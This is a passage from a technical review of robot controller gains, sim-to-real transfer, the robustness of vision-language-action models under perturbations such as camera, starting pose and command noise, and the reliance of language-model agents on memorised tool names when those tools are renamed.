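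Gains that suit the policy could still make demonstrations harder to record, so twelve people pushed a box with a real Franka arm in 1,297 trials, without knowing which gains were in use. They could adjust how their hand movements translated into commands before each setting was evaluated. With soft, heavily damped gains, they succeeded about as often as with other gains, or more often, and rated the control highly. The researchers then collected 100 human demonstrations at each corner of the grid and trained a policy on each set. The soft, heavily damped corner again gave the highest success rate, this time on the real arm and with demonstrations recorded separately for each setting.

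Common practice seems to differ. Bronars and colleagues examined several public collections of robot demonstrations, including the large DROID dataset, and found that the arms followed their commands with little lag. The collections rarely document the controller gains, but such close tracking suggests that the controllers were stiff.

### Reinforcement learning at the four extremes

Bronars and colleagues found no such pattern with reinforcement learning. They tried seven simulated tasks: reaching a set of joint angles, reaching a pose, lifting a cube, opening a drawer, turning a cube without grasping it, turning a cube in a robot hand, and walking with a G1 humanoid. On every task, they found a policy with at least 99% success at each of the four corners of the grid.

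They did so only after an automated search had retuned how the policy's output translates into a target. A soft joint needs a more distant target to push as hard as a stiff one, so a scaling that suits stiff gains can leave the soft joint too weak for the task.

These results prove that solutions exist, but not that the gains make no difference. The success thresholds could also hide differences in quality. For example, the humanoid counted as successful if it moved at more than 40% of the requested speed.

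The researchers examined two tasks more closely to see whether some gains made it easier to find training settings that worked. The proportion of settings that worked varied with the gains, but no region of the grid was easier on both tasks. Policies with a working setting learned at similar speeds. The clearest exception was the humanoid with soft, lightly damped joints, for which the search found only one workable setting.

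Bronars and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning adapts because the policy trains on the results of its own commands, so it can learn to compensate for a controller that amplifies its errors. A cloned policy learns only from the demonstrator's commands, without this feedback.

### A good fit and a bad transfer

The third experiment moved policies from simulation to a real Franka arm. For each of the 49 gain settings, the researchers first fitted a separate simulator. The real joints followed a small sine wave for four seconds, and a search adjusted the simulated stiffness, damping, friction and armature to match this movement. The fit was best for stiff, heavily damped gains, with an error less than a tenth of that at other settings. It was worst for soft, heavily damped gains.

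They then trained reaching policies in the fitted simulators and ran them on the arm 30 times per setting. The table gives the mean squared difference between the simulated and real movements, with the position and velocity errors added together.

| Reaching task | Stiff and heavily damped | All other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles, fixed simulator | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| Joint angles, parameters randomised by up to 10% | 0.060 | 0.018 |
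| Pose of the end of the arm, fixed simulator | 0.198 | 0.123 |

The controller settings with the most accurate simulators transferred worst. When transfer failed, the real arm usually oscillated rapidly. The controller was stable when it received smooth commands, so the oscillation came from the feedback loop between policy and controller. Bronars and colleagues propose that a small modelling error first makes the policy issue a slightly different command. A stiff, heavily damped controller then responds with a large torque, which moves the arm further from anything the policy saw in training and makes the next command worse. As evidence, when the gains were stiff and heavily damped, the policies' observations on the real arm would have been very unlikely in simulation. With soft, heavily damped gains, the simulated and real observations overlapped closely.

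The identification test could not reveal this problem, because its commands did not depend on how the arm moved. The sine wave was also slow, apparently one cycle every two seconds, so it revealed little about fast vibrations. Offline replay error had the same weakness in the 13-space study.

Randomising the fitted parameters by up to 10% did not stop the oscillation, and the average error was higher than without randomisation. This is fairly weak evidence against randomisation in general, because the range was much narrower than the one for the controller's gains in the puck-pushing experiment. The fitted parameters also did not include delay, which can itself cause oscillation.

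Part of the effect may come from the simulator. It computed the physics 100 times a second, while the real controller updated 1,000 times a second, and the researchers accept that this difference contributed to the gap. Such coarse steps would probably be least accurate for strong, rapidly changing torques. The error measure also includes velocity, so an arm that reaches its goal but trembles there scores badly, which is a real fault in a robot but a different one from missing the goal.

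### Sending fewer commands

Lowering the policy's frequency reduced the oscillation. Bronars and colleagues trained new policies at 10, 20, 50 and 100 commands a second and ran them across the whole grid of gains. They counted a run as a jitter failure if the velocity of any joint still varied by more than 0.04 rad/s in the last two seconds. The threshold hardly matters, since the median variation was 0.001 rad/s for arms that had settled and 0.675 rad/s for those that jittered. The share of jitter failures fell from 21.8% at 100 commands a second to 5.0% at 10, with the steepest drop between 50 and 20.

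Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis (2022), in *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion*, had seen the same pattern in walking. They trained policies for the four-legged ANYmal C at frequencies from 5 to 200 Hz, with an actuator network but no randomised dynamics. On the real robot, the 200 Hz policy made the joints vibrate. The vibration weakened at lower frequencies, and the researchers recorded none at 25 Hz or below. With an 8 Hz policy, the robot could still walk at 1.5 m/s. At 5 Hz, it was stable only at low speeds because the policy reacted too late to recover the robot's balance.

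They explain this with a simulated joint that follows a moving target at stiffnesses of 50, 65, 80 and 95. When the target changes 200 times a second, the policy observes the joint in mid-movement, where the gains make a visible difference. When the target changes five times a second, the joint reaches almost the same position before each new command at all four stiffnesses, so the slower policy needs less information about the controller.

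By this reasoning, a slow policy should also tolerate later changes in gains, provided the joint settles between commands. Gangapurwala and colleagues warn that this fails if the controller has too much or too little damping. For example, a joint with a stiffness of 100 N/m and a damping of 200 N·s/m takes about two seconds to cover 63% of the distance to its target, so even at 10 commands a second it is far from settled when the next command arrives. The experiments on the Franka arm included many such settings, so settling can't fully explain why slower commands helped there.

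### Changing the gains beneath a trained policy

In the retargeting example, the policy for a stiffness of 100 N/m and a damping of 20 N·s/m sets a target 7 cm ahead of the joint to push with 5 N. If an engineer raises the stiffness to 500 N/m and changes nothing else, the same command produces 33 N.

If the engineer knows both sets of gains, software could use the retargeting formula to correct for the change. It would calculate the torque that the old controller would have applied, then the command that makes the new controller apply it. The software would have to run much faster than the policy, because the right command changes as the joint moves. Bronars and colleagues used the formula only on recorded data, so how well this would work on a robot is an open question.

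Randomising the gains in training avoids the need to know them. Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025), in *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, tested this with policies meant to control many four-legged robots. They generated training robots from four commercial models and compared several ways of choosing the gains:

- a formula sets the gains from the robot's total mass, with some random variation
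- the gains lie close to values known to work for robots of similar mass
- the gains come from a wide range, with every value equally likely
- the range starts at a tenth of its full width, then widens when the policy follows commands well and narrows when it does badly

The last method, the researchers' own, resembles the automatic randomisation used for the robot hand, except that a single number scales the ranges for both bodies and gains. It also revisits robots of intermediate difficulty for the policy. None of the policies received the gains as an input, but they received estimates of the robot's speed and body based on its recent motion.

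In the fixed-policy test, the trained policies ran on a simulated A1 and a simulated ANYmal, which is about four times as heavy, over a grid of stiffness and damping values. A four-second run succeeded if the robot did not collide with itself and only its feet touched the ground. The policies trained on wide or adaptive ranges worked over the largest areas of the grid. With one version of the mass formula, almost none of the stiffness and damping values considered safe for ANYmal's motors worked.

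Rytz and colleagues judged the size of these areas by eye from coloured maps, so it's hard to say how much the wider ranges helped. The adaptive method also changed which bodies the policy trained on, so the gains may explain little of its small advantage over the wide range. The success measure doesn't include whether the robot walked at the requested speed.

On a real ANYmal, the wide and adaptive policies both walked safely at a stiffness of 85 with a damping of either 0.5 or 1.0. Doubling the damping raised their errors in following speed and turning commands by 8 to 18%. With the lower damping, both also walked with an extra 13 kg on the robot's back. This is useful evidence that a policy can tolerate a change of controller on hardware, although the tests covered only one stiffness and two damping values.

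Two policies trained with narrower gain ranges failed to walk on the same robot. The researchers ran them at dampings of 5 and 2, the values from the original projects, but consider dampings of 1.5 and above close to or beyond the safe limit for this robot. The failures therefore don't show how the policies would have performed at a damping of 0.5. None of the methods performed consistently well on a simulated Laikago, a robot model not used in training, so training with many gains did not compensate for an unfamiliar body.

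### How stiff should the controller be?

On the Franka arm, higher stiffness predicted a larger error after transfer in all three conditions, even though engineers usually choose stiff gains for precise work because a stiff joint follows its commands closely. The tracking-error finding from the 13-space study also seems to support stiff gains. Policies in that study tended to transfer better when the arm could nearly reach its target within one step, and the obvious way to achieve that is to raise the stiffness.

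The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 13-space study did not test whether a stiffer controller helps. A small tracking error can come from a policy that commands small movements, which keeps the torques low, or from a controller that pulls hard towards distant targets. Of these, only a stiffer controller increases the torque produced by each error in the command. Damping also slows the joint, so the stiff, heavily damped settings that transferred worst may not have had the smallest tracking errors.

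It is unclear how much stiffness contributes to the transfer error. Stiffness predicted the error more strongly than damping did when the task was to reach certain joint angles, but less strongly when the task was to reach a pose. Laikago policies trained with stiff joints failed on the real robot, which is further evidence against high stiffness.

There is still a good argument for stiffness, because a soft joint gives way more under an unexpected load. Suppose a policy learned to hold a 5 N load and the load increases to 7 N. Until the policy reacts, the joint sags by a further 2 cm at 100 N/m, but only by 0.4 cm at 500 N/m. The cloning experiments trained and tested each policy under the same dynamics, so they included the benefit of soft gains when commands contain errors, but not the extra sag when a load changes. Cloned policies are also the least likely to have been trained on correcting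 that sag. Further experiments could test whether soft gains keep their advantage by cloning policies at several stiffnesses, then changing the load without retraining them.

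## Vision-language-action models: many robots in training, perturbations in testing

A cloned policy depends heavily on its demonstrations, and the largest cloned policies in robotics, called vision-language-action models, learn from demonstrations recorded on many different robots. These models are neural networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Most start from a network already trained on images and text from the web. Developers hope that data from one robot will improve the control of another, and that the model will cope with conditions its demonstrations did not include.

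### One command format for many robots

In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled more than a million recorded trajectories from 22 types of robot. To train one network on arms with different joints, the researchers converted the commands to a common format of seven numbers. Three numbers give the gripper's position, three give its orientation, and one gives how far it opens. The researchers rescaled these numbers separately for each dataset.

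This format only partly aligns actions across robots. The numbers can stand for positions, changes in position or velocities, and the axes can point in different directions on different robots. The same output might move one arm 5 cm forwards and make another drift sideways at 5 cm per second, so the network must infer from the images which robot it is controlling. The format also does not specify delay or the controller's gains.

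Pooling the data still helped. On robots with small datasets, the smaller of the project's two main models, RT-1-X, had an average success rate about 50% higher than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots. On robots with large datasets, RT-1-X did no better than the same network trained on that robot's data alone, but the much larger RT-2-X outperformed that network. RT-2-X was also about three times as successful as its predecessor at getting one of Google's robots to perform skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. These results came from retraining the models on pooled data that included recordings from every robot tested.

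### Moving a skill to another robot

Google DeepMind tested this kind of transfer more directly in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). One set of weights controls the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and the humanoid Apollo. Its predecessor, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), learned from ALOHA data and needed fine-tuning for each of the other two robots. After fine-tuning, it averaged 63% on the Franka tasks.

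For the transfer test, the team gave each robot tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. It compared a model trained on one robot's data, one trained on all three robots' data, and one that also used a training recipe called Motion Transfer. The recipe is meant to align the movements of different robots, but the method section doesn't explain how. The team ran the tests itself on physical robots, alternating between models at the same workstation so that changes in the equipment would affect all models equally.

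| Robot | Its own training data | Effect of adding other robots' data | Effect of adding Motion Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | large | small | clear gain |
| Two Franka arms | moderate | gain | further gain |
| Apollo | scarce | largest gain | less pronounced |

The models trained on one robot did poorly on these tasks, while the full method completed some of them. The team presents the scores as plots and suggests that Motion Transfer helped Apollo less because a humanoid differs so much from the other two robots.

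The training data included all three robots, and only the combination of robot and task was new. This is a weaker test than giving a policy a body it has never controlled, as some of the walking experiments did, but it does show that what the model learned about a task is at least partly separable from the robot that demonstrated it.

### Seven perturbations of one benchmark

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a Franka arm carries out 40 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best models succeed more than 95% of the time, so their scores do little to distinguish them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, therefore ran a fixed-policy test on ten trained models, changing one of seven conditions at a time.

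The table shows two of the ten models, and its last column averages the loss over all ten. π0 ("pi-zero") comes from the company Physical Intelligence. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA, an open model trained on over 970,000 trajectories from the Open X-Embodiment collection.

| Perturbation | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Average loss, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | – |
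| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60 points |
| Image noise and blur | 79.4% | 76.7% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 25 points |
| Background textures | 78.5% | 92.4% | 23 points |

To change the starting pose, the researchers shifted the arm's joints at random by between 0.1 and 0.5. They give no unit, but if these are radians, the largest shift is about 29 degrees. None of the ten models succeeded more than 50.3% of the time after this change.

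Changing the starting pose changes the initial state but not the dynamics, so a given command still has the same effect in a given state. A policy that steered the gripper towards the object from its current position should hardly be affected. The models seem instead to have learned movements that begin from the usual pose, and Fei and colleagues conclude that some of them repeat memorised trajectories without relying on visual input. However, the test can't fully separate poor control from poor perception, because a new pose also changes the images: the arm looks different from outside, and any wrist camera points somewhere else.

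The result still matters for changes in dynamics, because a heavier load or a weaker motor takes the arm off its usual path, and the policy then has to act from positions that its demonstrations may never have included. A policy that fails from an unusual starting pose will probably struggle to correct such a deviation. However, a good score on this test is not evidence of robustness to changed dynamics, since a policy that can start from any pose could still fail under a long delay.

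In practice, several conditions often change at once, as when a technician replaces an arm and moves the camera. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of perturbations, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If two perturbations acted independently, and one left 60% of the original successes and the other left 50%, together they would leave 30%. The measured success rates were consistently lower than independence would predict, so testing perturbations one at a time makes the model look more robust than it is.

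### When a model ignores its input

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm, but this may be because the models make little use of it, rather than because they understand language well. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as with the real one on tasks that involve picking up different objects. Its success fell substantially only on the long, multi-stage tasks.

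They then changed the task in the instruction. In a scene where the model had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, for example, they told it to pick up the tomato sauce and counted only that as a success. Success rates dropped almost to zero. In nearly all the cases they examined, the familiar scene led the model to carry out the original task despite the new instruction.

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the correct action, so a model that ignores language will pass a rewording test. To find out whether a model uses an input, an experimenter has to change that input so that the correct action changes too.

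The results for changes to the images were similarly misleading. Five of the ten models lost little performance when extra objects appeared in the scene. Moving the target object did much more harm, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where it would be. Several models also seemed resistant to changes in lighting. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three of these models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of trials using the wrist camera alone. With both cameras blacked out, their success rate was close to zero. Their resistance to lighting changes therefore came largely from the wrist camera, whose close-up view changed less.

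Some newer models still have this problem. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a model that reverts to the task it was trained on when the instruction asks for another. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) gives results on LIBERO-Pro, another perturbed version of the benchmark. π0.5, a successor to π0, scored under 1% on different tasks in familiar scenes and 21% when objects swapped positions, but about 96% on each of the other two kinds of perturbation. The project's model, also trained only on LIBERO, scored 57% on each of the first two and 73% and 60% on the others. The models' averages, 53% for π0.5 and 62% for the project's model, are much closer than their scores on any one kind of perturbation.

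A model can also keep succeeding while its movements get worse. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) measures the duration, path length and jerkiness of successful attempts, and finds that these can change substantially under perturbation. Near people or fragile objects, these changes could matter as much as a lower success rate.

### Noise in the commands

None of the seven LIBERO-Plus perturbations changes how the arm carries out a command. Two separate 2025 projects, both called RobustVLA, come closer to doing so by adding noise to the model's actions.

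The first study, *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 disturbances on LIBERO, five of which altered the commands. The table compares π0 with a version trained to resist such disturbances. Commands appear to range from −1 to 1.

| Disturbance of the command | Level | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Uniform noise | between −0.04 and 0.04 | 63.5% | 69.8% |
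| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of 0.3 | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Constant bias | 0.03 | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| Jumps to an extreme value | 5% probability | 52.7% | 58.7% |
| Sudden spikes | size 1, 5% probability | 51.7% | 59.7% |

A constant bias of 0.03 did more harm than random noise with a standard deviation ten times as large. This makes sense if each command is a change in the gripper's pose, as is usual in LIBERO. Without correction, a bias b adds up to n × b over n steps, while independent random errors of typical size σ add up to only about σ√n. With these values, the two totals are equal after 100 steps, and the total from bias is larger from then on. Soft, heavily damped gains similarly averaged out random errors but not constant ones.

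The training method looks for the most harmful small error in each demonstrated action. π0 produces an action by starting from random numbers and moving them step by step in a learned direction, a technique called flow matching. Its training loss L(A) measures how far the learned direction is from the one that leads to the demonstrated action A. Guo and colleagues search for the error δ, limited in size to 0.03, that increases this loss the most. They then train on both versions:

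minimise L(A) + λ · max L(A + δ) over the model's weights, where the maximum runs over all allowed δ

They set λ to 1, so both versions count equally. This is a form of adversarial training, but the error changes only the label in a fixed dataset, so the model gets no data on where the arm would have ended up. In the action-robust reinforcement learning of Tessler and colleagues, by contrast, the simulated robot carried out the disturbed actions, and the policy had to recover from the results.

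This may be why the gains on command noise were modest. Average success over the five disturbances rose from 44.5% to 53.3%. A version trained only against errors in the actions reached 52.8%, so that part of the method produced nearly all of the average gain.

The headline figures are higher because they cover all 17 disturbances, including those that affect the images and instructions. Over the full set, RobustVLA averaged 76.6%, which is 14.0 points above π0 (62.6%) and 12.6 points above BYOVLA (64.0%), a method that edits distracting details out of the images. The largest improvement was on images with dead pixels, from 20.8% to 93.8%. When a 200 N force occasionally pushed the robot, which is closer to a change in dynamics, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

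On a real FR5 arm, Guo and colleagues disturbed the motor calibration and the communication link, along with the lighting, images and instructions. On one task, π0 trained on 25 demonstrations succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed trials, and RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 65% and 95%. These scores combine all the kinds of disturbance, so they don't show how much RobustVLA helped with motor disturbances alone.

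The other project, *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), continues training a model with reinforcement learning. It penalises the model for reacting too sharply to small changes in the images and for changing its average action too much from one update to the next. The table shows average success on LIBERO with Gaussian noise in the actions.

| Model | Standard deviation 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Average |
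|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 77.5% | 42.5% | 18.4% | 46.1% |
| RIPT-VLA (earlier reinforcement learning) | 84.7% | 48.1% | 18.8% | 50.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.4% | 52.3% | 20.7% | 53.5% |
| RobustVLA | 88.5% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 54.8% |

The lead over OpenVLA-OFT is 1.3 points, which could be chance even with 50 trials for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks at each noise level. The lead over RIPT-VLA is clearer, at 4.3 points.

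Zhang and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far the model's return falls below an expert's. In simplified form, for some factor C that depends on the task,

gap ≤ C · (ε + Σ δ_i + σ√d)

Here ε is the initial model's distance from the expert, δ_i is the size of the i-th update, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and d is the number of values in a command. The penalty on large updates reduces the δ_i terms but does not change the noise term σ√d. The theory is therefore a better argument for steadier training than for resistance to noise. Zhang and colleagues leave changes in dynamics to future work.

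The noise levels in the two papers are hard to compare. Guo and colleagues report that π0 failed completely at a noise level of 0.1, but they do not say which kind of noise they used. In the other paper, π0 succeeded 77.5% of the time with Gaussian noise of that size. The uniform noise in the first table is also surprisingly damaging for a standard deviation of only about 0.023. The two projects may have scaled or applied the noise differently, so comparing their noise levels requires knowing the units and how the noise varied over time.

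A third project, *DS-VLA* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested brief disturbances by corrupting the commands for 10 to 35 steps near the start of a trial. It also reversed the gripper command or forced the gripper shut. The DS-VLA model, whose action network keeps an internal memory loosely based on biological neurons, succeeded in 87.35% of disturbed trials, compared with 91.6% of normal ones. Four other models scored between 23.90% and 39.45% when disturbed, although three of them did better than DS-VLA under normal conditions. The difference is large, but the researchers designed the test protocol themselves, and other groups would need to repeat it with the same disturbances.

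### Training on perturbed data

Fei and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would help. They generated over 20,000 successful trajectories with changes to the camera, lighting, background, instructions, image quality and surrounding objects, and used them to fine-tune a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had been trained on all the LIBERO tasks together. They tested the fine-tuned model on the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which has 10,030 perturbed tasks and leaves out tasks that were easy for most models.

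| Perturbation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 67.9% | 79.5% |
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |

The new data contained no changes to the starting pose, which probably explains why performance under those changes improved only slightly. The researchers made the data by replaying the recorded actions from the original demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the successful runs, which helps explain the omission. Replay works if only the background has changed, but if the arm starts somewhere else, the same changes in pose bring it to the wrong place. New starting poses would need new demonstrations or a policy that can already recover from them.

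Training on similar camera viewpoints improved the model's performance on the test viewpoints. The training and test viewpoints differed by 5 degrees, so this improvement is not evidence that the model could handle a very different camera position.

The order of training may matter too. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) first trains the model on increasingly corrupted images and instructions, then returns to clean data so that it regains its precision. On OpenVLA, this raised success by up to 12.6 points for kinds of corruption included in training and up to 7.8 points for kinds left out. The experiments did not disturb the actions or the dynamics.

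Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since 2025. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 79.5% for a model trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, about the same as Fei and colleagues achieved by training on perturbed data. It lists models trained on LIBERO-Plus data separately, which is useful because only models trained without that data face unfamiliar perturbations. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair in Physical AI Systems* (2026) reports 85.0% overall but only 66% on the long tasks.

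These totals don't show how well models handle a new starting pose. Without training on the perturbed tasks, the model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 80.0% overall but 60.8% from changed starting poses. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% overall and 75.7% from changed poses under the same condition. Its score from changed poses is a large improvement on the 46.2% of the best model in the original study. But the *MachEmbodied-U0* model scores 99.0% on the unperturbed benchmark, so changing the starting pose still lowers its score by about 23 points.

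### Friction, wear and payload

LIBERO-Plus doesn't vary motor strength, friction, payload, delay or controller gains. Adding noise to the commands is only a rough substitute. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, point out that a real arm's errors depend on its pose and recent movements, and that an error in one joint moves the gripper differently from an error in another. They built a simulated benchmark, RoboStress, that reproduces four such effects in the joints:

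- Friction is strongest when a joint is barely moving, so a small command may not move it at all.
- If the controller assumes the wrong weight when it compensates for gravity, part of the weight still pulls on each joint. The size of this pull depends on the arm's pose.
- Worn gears have slack, known as backlash. If the slack is 0.5 degrees on either side, the motor has to turn a full degree after reversing before the joint follows.
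- A joint bends slightly under load, like the loaded joint on a rail, except that the spring is in the mechanism and not in the controller.

RoboStress combines these effects into seven scenarios. Two simulate a robot whose friction or backlash increases during a trial as its temperature changes, and four simulate wear in different parts of the arm. The last simulates a heavy payload by increasing the gravity error and the bending while the gripper holds an object. This captures the sag that the weight causes, but apparently not the extra inertia that makes a heavy object harder to start and stop.

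Lee and colleagues also propose a remedy that adapts the model while the robot works. After each step, the software subtracts the commanded movement from the measured one. If the model commands 10 mm and the arm moves 8 mm, the difference is −2 mm, and the software trains the model to command 12 mm in that situation. This training changes only a small set of added weights, and the controller stays the same.

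Without a limit, this rule would overcorrect. Suppose the arm always falls 2 mm short. The new command of 12 mm then produces the intended 10 mm, but the arm still moves 2 mm less than commanded, so the next target is 14 mm. A penalty for moving the added weights far from their initial values limits this drift. In the loaded joint, the policy instead compared the joint's position with the goal, so the correction stopped growing once the error was gone.

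The adapted model outperformed π0 and π0.5 in all seven scenarios. It also beat methods that build in robustness during training, including domain randomisation and a method designed for noisy commands. On two real Piper arms with different histories of use, adaptation raised the average success rate by more than 30 points on each arm. This comparison is especially useful because it involves actual wear. Because the model's weights change during use, these gains don't show that a fixed policy can tolerate wear.

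RoboStress does not vary delay or the controller's gains. *RADAR* (2026) includes delay by running the model and the robot as separate processes, and it enforces limits on the arm's velocity and acceleration. The fixed-policy test that Rytz and colleagues ran on walking robots would directly measure the effect of gains if it were repeated on these models.

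## Language-model agents whose tools are renamed

A language-model agent acts by writing text. Its prompt lists the available tools, each with a name, a description and a call format. The model writes a call such as search[red shoes], and a program checks it against the list and runs the tool. The name and format are low-level details in the same sense as a robot's controller gains, because they come between a decision and its effect, and the designer could have chosen others that serve the task equally well.

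Renaming should be easier to handle than a change of controller. When a joint becomes five times stiffer, a robot's policy has to infer the change from the movements that follow, but a language model can read a tool's new name in its prompt, next to a description of what the tool does. If the model still fails, it has probably learned to produce particular words in particular situations rather than to choose tools by their function.

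### New names in sixteen environments

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. The tasks include online shopping, household chores described in text, database queries and simple science experiments. The method, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), puts a small program between the model and the environment. The program replaces the action names in everything the model reads, then translates the model's calls back into the original names, so the environment runs unchanged.

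Each environment has two versions with renamed actions. One uses synonyms, so "search" becomes "query" and "click" becomes "select". The other uses meaningless symbols such as z1 and z2. Both versions keep the action descriptions in the prompt. The program rejects the old names with an error message, so the model can't succeed by using them from memory.

The main question was how renaming affects agents trained by behaviour cloning, which here means fine-tuning a model to copy recorded runs by a stronger model. AgentLM and Agent-FLAN are open models trained this way on runs from AgentBench. The GPT models in the table did not have this training and are included for comparison. The scores are for AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated shop, and measure how well the chosen product fits the request.

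| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

AgentLM-14B scored highest with the original names, but its score fell almost to zero when two words were changed. GPT-3.5's score rose slightly with the new names.

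GPT-5-mini is an exception. It had not been fine-tuned on these runs, yet it coped with synonyms but did far worse with symbols. In AgentGym's version of the shop, though, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either kind of renaming. Meaningless names can therefore be hard even for a model that has not memorised the old ones, so the synonym results are better evidence of memorisation.

The cloned agents' scores did not drop sharply in every environment. On database tasks, AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-14B scored at least as well with the new names as with the old ones, while AgentLM-70B fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and to 13.3 with symbols. Agent-FLAN's scores changed little outside WebShop, but in most of those environments they were below 11 even with the original names, so they had little room to fall.

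### The same model before and after training

The AgentBench comparison mixes the effect of cloning with differences between models. For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues tested four models before and after fine-tuning them. These are the scores for one of the four, Qwen3-8B.

| Environment | Names | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | original | 10.8 | 86.4 |
| | synonyms | 13.3 | 80.4 |
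| | symbols | 14.6 | 84.7 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | original | 60.1 | 86.2 |
| | synonyms | 55.3 | 67.1 |
| | symbols | 50.8 | 59.5 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | original | 46.0 | 51.0 |
| | synonyms | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| | symbols | 52.0 | 37.5 |

Training improved the agent in WebShop, SciWorld and ALFWorld when the tools kept their original names, so a test using only those names would have counted all three as successes. In WebShop, almost all of the improvement remained after the tools were renamed. In SciWorld, training added 26 points with the original names but only 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. In ALFWorld, it added 5 points with the original names but lowered the score by 10 to 15 points with new ones.

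Gu and colleagues suggest that an agent memorises names when it has to learn many actions from limited data. The counts for SciWorld, with 26 names, and ALFWorld, with 13, are consistent with this. But WebShop has only two names in both collections, so the number of actions can't explain why AgentLM's performance collapsed there while Qwen3-8B's did not. The two agents started from different base models and trained on different recordings, and either difference could be responsible.

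### Repeating a call that no longer works

Some agents failed to use feedback and kept using an old name after the environment had given them the new one. In one WebShop run, the agent called "click", received a message that "click" was invalid and that it should use "press", and then called "click" again. In SciWorld with synonyms, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B made about 13 such outdated calls per task, compared with 0.15 before fine-tuning. Recordings of a capable model probably contain few examples of recovering from a wrong name.

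To measure this preference directly, Gu and colleagues offered the old name and its synonym together, with both leading to the same action. For K tasks, they define interface reliance as

IR = exp( (1/K) Σ log[ (n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1) ] )

where n_old and n_new count how often the agent used each name in a task. A value of 3 means that the agent used the old name about three times as often. The logarithm keeps one long task from dominating. If an agent uses only the new name once in one task and only the old name 20 times in another, the two ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but IR is 3.2.

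AgentLM-70B had an IR of 9.9 in ALFWorld, where GPT-3.5 had 0.96. In WebShop, AgentLM-70B had an IR of 0.93, which suggests no preference for the old names, even though its performance collapsed when they were removed. The way IR is calculated may explain this. The researchers ran every task twice, listing the old names first in one run and second in the other, and averaged the results. An agent that always used whichever name came first would score 1, and so would an agent that made no valid calls. An IR near 1 therefore doesn't show that an agent can do without the old names.

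Reinforcement learning might avoid the problem because it rewards results instead of copied words. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared it with cloning on Qwen2.5-7B, using map searches and calculations in a simulated environment. They replaced tool names with synonyms or random identifiers, and also set a "semantic trap", in which a tool keeps its familiar name but its new description forbids using it. The trap is more revealing than renaming because it changes the correct action, as telling the robot models to pick up a different object did. Both training methods lost performance under these changes. The cloned agent depended more on memorised names, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning made better use of descriptions but was poor at recognising tasks it could not solve.

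### Randomising the tool list

Domain randomisation, which prepared the robot hand for unfamiliar physics, can also be applied to tool lists. In *AgentRobustBench* (earlier titled *When Simulation Lies*), Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first measured which changes do the most harm. They applied 22 kinds of change to 199 short tasks and tested 21 models. Each kind of change corresponds to a reported software fault or a published finding.

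| What changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | typing errors in the user's request | under 5 points |
| Available tools | a second tool with the same name and the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Names, costs and response times | an expensive tool whose name ends in "Budget" | about 40 points |
| Result of the first call | a timeout or an error message | about 30 points |

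The third group is the closest to renaming. Models usually erred by choosing a tool because its name sounded efficient, although its description listed a higher cost. Abbreviating the correct tool's name as well reduced performance the most. Larger models were not reliably better. For example, LoopTool-32B lost more accuracy than LoopTool-8B in both the third and fourth groups.

In the fourth group, the first call always fails, so the tool's effect changes as well as its interface. The agent passes if its next call is correct. This criterion makes sense after a timeout, but after an authorisation error, a real service would probably reject a repeated call too.

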